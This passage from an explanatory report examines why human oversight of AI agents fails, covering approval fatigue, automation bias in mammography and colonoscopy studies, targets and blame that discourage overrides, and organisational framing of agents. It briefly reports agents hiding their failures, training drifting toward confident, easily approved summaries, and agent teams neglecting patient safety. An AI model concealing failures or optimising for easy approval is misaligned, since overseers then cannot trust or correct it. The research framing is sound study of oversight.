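Bedard and colleagues want companies to limit how many agents one person oversees, just as they limit how many people a manager supervises. The quotations in Wladawsky-Berger (2026) don't include a specific limit. In the survey, self-reported productivity was lower among people using four or more AI tools than among people using up to three. This is a poor guide to the right number of agents, because the manufacturer's forty agents might all count as one tool. The earlier staffing formula is a better basis for a limit.

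### Drifting attention when errors are rare

Reviewers who have enough time can still miss errors, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that false negatives rise as the prevalence of a disease falls. He assumed that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have the disease. If software removed half of the scans, all of them healthy, the figure would rise only to 0.8%, so almost all the scans the radiologist read would still be healthy.

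A more accurate AI system makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a clerk checks 20 payments an hour and the agent gets one in 20 wrong. The clerk will see about one error an hour. If the agent improves to one error in 500, the clerk will see one every 25 hours, or about three working days, and may well stop expecting any.

The company may still be better off with the improved agent. If the clerk caught 80% of errors before the improvement and only 40% after it, the share of all payments that go out wrong would still fall from 1% to 0.12%. The danger is that the company keeps treating the clerk as a strong safeguard, perhaps to justify letting the agent make larger payments. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to see or the most expensive.

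Anthropic described approval fatigue among Claude Code's users, who get frequent approval requests, few of them harmful. One warning sign is that people approve complicated requests as quickly as simple ones.

### Accepting the AI's answer

Automation bias can affect even attentive reviewers who have plenty of time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

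Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists.

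*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, points out that real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one and that no patient depended on the answers. The figures are therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but not of how often it causes harm in a clinic. It is unclear whether the high error rate makes the bias look stronger or weaker than it would be in practice. Radiologists who notice several bad suggestions may become suspicious, so a system that is nearly always right could mislead them more easily when it does fail.

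Newer work shows that an AI tool can do more damage to human review by missing a problem than by raising a false alarm. In *Automation bias in action*, published in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they worked first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the details for 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the tool flagged something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without AI.

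The test had only ten readers and far more AI errors than they would normally meet, but it suggests a weakness in any review where software highlights the cases or details that deserve attention. Reviewers can check a flag and dismiss it, but when the software misses a problem, nothing prompts them to look, and they may take the lack of a flag as reassurance. If the invoice agent highlights unusual amounts, clerks may become worse at noticing an invoice for an ordinary amount from a supplier that doesn't exist.

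Looking mainly where the AI points is often a good strategy. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This habit helps when the AI marks the right place and hurts when it misses the cancer, so it could explain both the gain in accuracy and automation bias. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In breast screening, the benefits of AI support seem to outweigh the harm from automation bias.

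How readily people follow bad advice also varies. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In another experiment, described by Sánchez, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The bias may therefore have as much to do with how people take advice in general as with AI.

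### Losing the skill to judge

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, which was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

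This was an observational study, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall. The most serious is a heavier workload. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme at about the same time, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI). Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so workload could have caused part of what looks like lost skill. The patients also differed between the periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

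*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

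| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% (between days with AI) | 27.2% (after the AI was gone) | 36.3% (after the AI was gone) |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval allows for a modest loss but excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the improvement did not clearly last. Some of them performed few colonoscopies in the final phase, so a small lasting effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

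Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have been relying on help that wasn't there, and any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI altogether. This would be more a change in attention than a loss of ability, which is better news for training. But it would still be a concern for an organisation whose reviewers use AI most of the time and have to work without it during occasional breakdowns.

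The studies also concern doctors who look for growths themselves, not people who spend all day approving an AI system's decisions. Someone who never does the underlying work could plausibly lose more skill, and a new employee may never acquire it. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies everywhere.

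### Does overseeing agents damage the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it reliably, and that the way companies now build and deploy AI agents makes this worse.

The person who oversees an agent is often also its user. They have to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's steps and foresee what might go wrong, while the agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. They therefore start approving steps out of habit. Because they are no longer doing the work themselves, they also lose track of what is happening and practise their skills less. This leaves them poorly prepared to recognise a serious error when one occurs.

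Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems or judge their success. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour similar summaries, which will make careful review less likely.

This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It makes a convincing case that many products and policies require people to check AI but give them little help to do so. It also collects plenty of evidence that people over-rely on automated systems. Its evidence about agents is thinner. Some comes from research on experienced programmers, who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some comes from personal accounts, including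 a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post.

There is better evidence that relying on AI can weaken some of the skills oversight needs than that overseeing AI weakens them. The second claim is an inference, because much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. A reviewer who works through each case and compares their own answer with the AI's may keep practising their judgement, or even improve it. The feedback loop is also a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue.

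Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between results and actions is important, but it doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are, and the case of the Norwegian doctors is some evidence that people recover.

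Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. But they argue that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. They also point out that better tools can't give reviewers more time or a break. This is their strongest argument because it doesn't depend on any claim about permanent damage.

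Critics doubt the most ambitious alternative, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that even a capable agent will sometimes fail because different people want different things from it. They also doubt that training on people's preferences can replace oversight, since people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. METR found that agents sometimes hid their failures, which gives companies another reason not to wait for better-aligned AI.

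### What might help, and what researchers have tested

Reviewers are not always good judges of their own fatigue, so Mitchell and colleagues favour several remedies that don't rely on reviewers' own judgement. One is rotation, in which a company moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. They cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people using a flight simulator had to notice failures of an automated system. After doing the automated task by hand for ten minutes, participants caught more failures when the automation resumed. The experiment supports using short spells of manual work to restore attention, although a simulator session is very different from months of reviewing invoices.

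Setting aside time to practise without AI is meant to preserve skill over a longer period. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The Polish doctors similarly worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate still fell. The study had no group that used AI every day, so it could not test whether this practice helped preserve skill, but it suggests that switching the AI off from time to time may not be enough.

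Feedback may make the practice more useful. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. The clerks could process some invoices before seeing the agent's drafts, then compare the results with a supervisor. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet.

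Sending reviewers fewer but more informative requests gives them less to read and makes bad requests less rare among those they see. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents take routine steps alone, using software to check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions for people to review together. Suppose 100 requests an hour contain one bad payment. If software correctly clears 80 of the harmless ones, the clerk has 20 requests to review, including the bad payment, and five times as long for each. Anthropic has measured how many harmful actions its filter lets through, but those tests did not measure whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. A filter can also create the problem the breast-screening readers had if clerks assume that whatever it clears must be safe.

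Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received none. Because every participant had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped a little. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the experiment with 27 radiologists, reports that Dratsch's suggestions include showing the probability of each AI output and making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have also tested remedies that act at the moment of decision, such as having people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

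A company could also plant errors in the agent's work so that reviewers come across mistakes more often. If a reviewer missed one, that could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. Reviewers may react better if the company tells them in advance that it plants some errors and afterwards which ones it planted, because they can then judge the agent by its real mistakes.

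These remedies take different amounts of staff time. If each clerk at the manufacturer processed invoices by hand for one hour in a 40-hour week, the company would lose 2.5% of their reviewing time. A limit on cases per reviewer could mean hiring several more people. The company should therefore find out why its clerks miss errors before it chooses a remedy. If they miss errors even with plenty of time and no draft from the agent to influence them, they probably need practice more than a lighter workload.

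## How targets, weak authority and blame discourage intervention

A clerk with ample time and experience may see that a payment looks wrong and still approve it. Rejecting it could hurt the clerk's monthly figures, require a long form, or lead to an awkward conversation if the AI agent turns out to be right. Another clerk may not look closely, assuming somebody else will. Rest and training won't help much, because both clerks are responding sensibly to how the company has arranged their work.

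### Targets that reward agreement

A well-known example is NaviHealth, which belongs to the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group. It manages care for patients who leave hospital but still need time in a nursing home, and its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days each patient will need. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the US government's health cover for older and disabled people.

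The health news site STAT investigated how NaviHealth's employees used these estimates, drawing on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records (Goldsmith Awards, *Denied by AI*). According to STAT's account of its reporting in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who didn't keep close to the projections risked dismissal. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), the STAT reporter Bob Herman recounts that some employees spoke of a "moral crisis" in which patients were unfairly denied care.

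A 1% margin leaves little room for judgement. Suppose an employee handles 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. The predictions add up to 332 days, so the employee can allow about three extra days in total. One patient who needs another week would use about twice that, so others would have to go home earlier than predicted. The employee may be free to extend any one stay, but can't do it often, however wrong the predictions are.

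The target also makes it harder to find out whether the algorithm works. If employees arrange for patients to leave on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate in the records. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, will be low whether the algorithm is good or bad.

STAT's Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth. A NaviHealth medical director argued that she had recovered enough to lose her cover, citing an algorithm's prediction that she would need 16.6 days of care. Two days later, she received a payment denial. The doctor might have reached the same conclusion without the algorithm, but an estimate of how long a patient will need care is weak evidence that she has recovered.

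UnitedHealth replied that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage decisions, Kelly reports in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. This may be formally correct, but a guide works much like a rule if employees can lose their jobs for departing from it.

Patients' families brought a class action in November 2023, alleging that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. They based this figure on how often patients won when they appealed against a denial. It is a poor estimate of the error rate, because very few patients appealed and those with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to do so. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The US agency that runs Medicare had meanwhile told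 insurers that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's care.

Speed targets can have a similar effect even if they don't refer to the algorithm. If the manufacturer expects each clerk to clear 50 payments an hour, a clerk who spends ten minutes phoning a supplier falls eight payments behind. The manufacturer could avoid this by leaving queried payments out of the hourly figure.

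Paying people to find errors is an obvious alternative, but it gets more expensive as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that companies may have to spend more to motivate people to oversee a more reliable system. A simple calculation shows why. A careful check is worth the clerk's effort only if

reward for catching an error > cost of a check ÷ (chance of an error × chance of catching it)

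Suppose a check takes the clerk effort worth 50p and catches 80% of errors. To make checking worthwhile, the reward for each error caught has to exceed £12.50 if one payment in 20 is wrong, and £312.50 if one in 500 is. The company could instead pay for careful checks whether or not they find anything, but then it needs some way to tell whether the clerk checked carefully or just clicked "approve".

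### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Many approval screens let a reviewer accept with one click but require an explanation to reject. Managers have good reason to want the explanation. At the manufacturer, the head of finance operations can trace a shared fault only if clerks record why they changed a payment.

Only clerks who disagree with the agent have to do extra work. Suppose a clerk must handle 50 payments an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and each rejection requires a form that takes six minutes. Five rejections use up half the hour and leave 36 seconds to check each payment. The more errors the clerk finds, the less time there is to look for others. A clerk who doubts a payment but can't prove it is wrong will probably approve it.

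Having to give a reason doesn't always make people comply. Under a 2011 Kentucky law, judges had to consider a risk score when they set bail, and to explain any departure from the presumption that lower-risk defendants should go free without paying. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail, but that they returned to their old habits over time. Judges are much more independent than clerks, and giving a brief reason takes them little effort. The effect of such a rule probably depends on how long the explanation takes and who can punish the person for giving it.

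The manufacturer could replace the long form with a short list of reasons and let the supervisor add details later. It could also ask clerks to explain some approvals. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions justify them in their own words. Requiring explanations for approvals would make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal, but clerks who have to write them fifty times an hour will soon start pasting in the same sentence.

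### Fear of being wrong against the system

The EDPS notes that overseers may choose not to override an output because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. A wrong override is the overseer's own mistake, whereas an overseer who wrongly accepts an output has only repeated the system's error, and colleagues have probably done the same.

Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the system is wrong. Let A be the blame for accepting a wrong output and R the blame for rejecting a right one. Rejecting is the safer choice for the reviewer only if

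p > R ÷ (A + R)

If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting bring equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimise blame should reject whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly rejecting brings four times as much blame, the reviewer should reject only when more than 80% sure that the system is wrong, so a clerk who is 70% sure that an invoice is fraudulent does better personally by approving it. But if a fraudulent payment would cost the company £10,000 and delaying a good one would cost £50, the company should want the clerk to stop any payment with more than a 0.5% chance of fraud.

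Managers can bring these thresholds closer together by judging an override on the evidence the reviewer had at the time. They can still hold reviewers accountable, which may encourage careful checking. But if a supervisor questions every delayed payment and never an approved one, clerks will learn to let doubtful payments through.

Some overseers would accept the blame but lack the authority to act. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades after the pandemic had stopped the exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The government abandoned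 the grades within days of publishing the A-level results, after students protested.

### When the case seems to be someone else's

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording that sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening. This is an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

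The victim may be about as likely to get help from the larger group as from a single listener. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of acting, and decided independently, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them went for help. A company that increases the number of reviewers on a payment from one to five may likewise end up with about the same chance of stopping it, at five times the cost. The chance could even be lower, because reviewers who see that colleagues have approved a payment are not deciding independently.

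People can also leave a problem to an AI system, as they might to a colleague. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a company that named its AI agent Kevin. When something went wrong, staff asked why Kevin had made a mistake, although the agent can't lose a bonus or explain itself to a regulator.

### Calling an AI agent an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether presenting AI as an employee or teammate affects how carefully managers check its work. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI this way, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or workflow chart.

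About a week later, the researchers invited the same people to an experiment, which 857 completed. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly told each manager that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, or that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in all three conditions. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers analysed 813 managers, of whom 713 had usable scores for finding errors.

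The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of their flags that marked real errors. Managers could also ask for another review. The researchers expected most of them to say yes when nothing was at stake, so they had also planned a second version of the question. Almost everyone did say yes to the first version. In the second, asking for another review earned managers prize tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost them tickets if they had found more. The managers also divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

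The table gives the result for the "AI tool" label, with the change under the "AI employee" label in brackets.

| | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-finding score (F1) | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake | 46% (+2.6 points) | 45% (−3.1 points) | 50% (+22.1 points) |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% (−1.7 points) | 62% (+0.5 points) | 51% (−9.3 points) |
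| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% (+3.2 points) | 12% (+1.7 points) | 19% (+8.4 points) |

Across all managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, the F1 score fell by about 16% and requests for another review rose by 44%. Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where people already take the idea of an AI employee seriously, and that elsewhere it may sound like marketing.

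Several things support this interpretation. The managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers. The "human employee" label did not produce the same pattern. Wiles and colleagues also found that none of the other factors they checked explained the difference: frequent use of AI, working in the technology industry or working for a large company.

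But the subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, there were only about 60 for each label. The label's effect on F1 differed by an estimated 0.084 between the two kinds of organisation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the difference could be trivial or very large. The evidence is stronger for requests for review and weaker for responsibility. The researchers also measured many outcomes, which raises the risk that some differences arose by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists the main outcomes but does not mention this subgroup. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose the subgroup in advance.

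The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager might reasonably trust a system more after six months, which makes the effect of the word "employee" harder to isolate. The time difference probably can't explain the whole result, because Alex the human had also been there for six months. The researchers also did not decide which organisations put AI on their charts, so the experiment cannot show that changing a chart makes managers careless.

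The rise in requests for review may be partly good news. Managers in the "AI tool" group found on average only 41% of the planted errors, so most had reason to ask for help. In organisations with AI on the organisation chart, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance better. Emma Wiles, who led the study, told HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers were "kicking it down the road". That may be true, and somebody else still had to do the work, but many managers had missed most of the errors, so by then asking for a second review was the right decision.

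The figures in the table come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. HRD reports that a version published in July, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still includes the 16% fall. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) both give a fall of 18% without explaining that it applies only to a subgroup. In Harvard Business Review, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (including Wiles) add that treating AI as an employee can erode trust and professional identity. In the March draft, the evidence for this was a correlation in the survey, and the experiment found no clear effect on managers' attitudes to AI.

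The result is suggestive enough to justify a simple precaution. Wiles and colleagues recommend that every agent have a named human owner who answers for its work, along with minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions. The manufacturer would lose nothing by calling its system "the invoice agent" and naming the head of finance operations as its owner. It should worry much more about the 59% of errors that managers missed when they thought they were checking an ordinary tool's output.

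### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

AI agents can also leave problems to one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why and tested fixes in *Aligning AI Teams*.

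In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient it treated and $500 for each it sent home, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

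The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the software. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

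The researchers then changed how the team worked. In the most successful version, the project manager documented the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead. The lead was responsible for the finished system's safety and could change any file to fix a problem. The table shows the estimated gain over the ordinary team for all five models combined.

| | Gain in the share of sepsis cases caught |
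|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 points |
| Safety lead only | 26 points |
| One agent working alone | 24 points |
| Safety document only | 15 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to escalate concerns to the project manager, did not reliably close it either. Companies often try the same measures with people.

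Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often than agents working alone. When the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the lone agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, although other differences between runs could have affected both the behaviours and the results.

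In a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Combining the safety lead with the document again worked best. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, so a better model does not reliably make a team either safer or less safe.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people. The agents had no careers to protect, so fear of blame can't explain why they stayed within their own tasks. A narrow job description may be enough to make a capable worker ignore problems outside it, and this could well be true of people too. But people also get tired, resent interference and notice who gets promoted. If a company names a safety lead, other employees may stop looking for problems because they think safety is the lead's job. The lead may also hesitate to overrule a senior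 colleague, a difficulty that a coding agent with permission to edit every file did not face.

Companies could therefore test the experiment's approach on their own staff. The most useful detail to copy is that the safety lead had both the duty to check the whole system and the power to change it. At the manufacturer, one person could be responsible for following a sample of payments from invoice to bank and have the authority to pause the agents. The experiment provides no evidence that a memo telling all the clerks that safety is everyone's responsibility would work.

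### Oversight in name only

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for review that exists on paper while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. They don't estimate how common this is. An organisation may arrive at it by accident, for example by adding agents without adding reviewers, but it may also find the arrangement convenient.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, developed this suspicion into an argument against relying on human oversight. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

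1. Governments want to use algorithms for decisions in which errors and unfairness can seriously harm people.
2. Policymakers try to prevent the harm by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them.
4. The requirement still reassures officials and the public, so governments can adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.
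5. When an algorithm does harm, its makers and the agency that chose it can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green concludes that these policies can protect flawed algorithms better than they protect the public. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight they propose. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency could use the algorithm.

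His claim about blame builds on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

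The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been watching television and deserved some of the blame, but investigators had also faulted Uber's design.

Critics can object that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. Much of the evidence comes from reviewers with too little time, training or authority, and it doesn't show that well-supported reviewers would fail. Even a weak check can be useful if nobody treats it as a strong one. But giving people authority may not be enough, since overseers in an EU experiment on hiring and lending followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. Green's own proposal allows human oversight where there is evidence for it, so the dispute is largely over who has to provide that evidence.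 It seems reasonable to expect the organisation that wants to use the system to provide it.

The claim that oversight requirements lead governments to adopt bad algorithms is harder to establish, because we would need to know what they would have done otherwise. Some might have rejected the algorithm, but others might have used it with no human review. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and test for accuracy, so human oversight is not supposed to make up for a bad system. Still, UnitedHealth's reply about NaviHealth shows that having a human decision-maker can help a company defend itself, because if the algorithm is only a guide, the people who followed it are responsible for each denial.

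A nominal reviewer can also have legal value for an organisation. EU data protection law gives people special protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to put a person at the end. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's advice, organisations should treat the system as though it were deciding alone. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Courts and regulators can therefore reduce the legal benefit of nominal review without abandoning human oversight.

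People can also blame the AI instead of the nearest person. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers shifted blame from themselves to the AI. O'Donnell warns that agents could become convenient to blame for bad human decisions, and gives the example of a strike on a girls' school in Iran, which many people blamed on Anthropic's Claude. O'Donnell thinks the evidence points to a series of human errors. Whether the operator or the machine gets the blame, the people who chose the system and set the targets can escape it. In Wiles's "AI tool" group, managers assigned only about 5% of the responsibility to their organisation's leaders.

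Green's alternative could fail in the same way as human oversight. A public body might approve an algorithm after a poorly attended hearing, based on documents that nobody on the panel understands. In a 2023 article on human oversight and "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux instead assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. He borrows from the way democracies constrain officials, for example by requiring them to justify decisions and limiting how long they hold power. On this view, the NaviHealth employees needed permission to disagree with a prediction, and also someone outside the company's chain of command who could find out about the 1% target and order the company to drop it.

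## Controls added after an AI system is in use

Organisations often learn that their oversight is weak only when something goes wrong. By then staff depend on the AI system, so managers tend to keep it running and add a check. This is a retrofitted control, one added to an AI system or workflow already in use.

Suppose the manufacturer finds that its invoice agent sometimes pays a bill twice because the supplier sent one copy by email and another by post. The head of finance operations could add a retrofitted control by having a clerk search the past three months' payments before each new one goes out, without changing the agent. If she instead switched off automatic payments for a week while IT investigated, that would be a temporary restriction. Getting the vendor to make the agent compare new invoices with old ones would be a repair of the AI itself.

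She might well do all of these at once. The restriction ends after a week, and the repair takes little further effort once the vendor has made it, but the clerk's search takes up time every day until somebody decides to stop it. If the duplicates disappear, she won't know whether she still needs the search.

The same search would have been a designed-in control if the manufacturer had planned it before the agent's first payment. The manufacturer could then have hired enough clerks and made the approval screen show similar past invoices. A control is designed in if the organisation decides on it before the system is in use, even if it takes effect much later. Utah's rule that a severe adverse event brings back full physician review was designed in, because the state wrote it in advance. Utah retrofitted a tighter limit when it later removed two drugs from Doctronic's pilot.

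One advantage of adding a control late is that the organisation already knows what kinds of mistake the system makes, but it risks guarding only against the mistake that has just embarrassed it.

### What organisations usually add

| | Example at the manufacturer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
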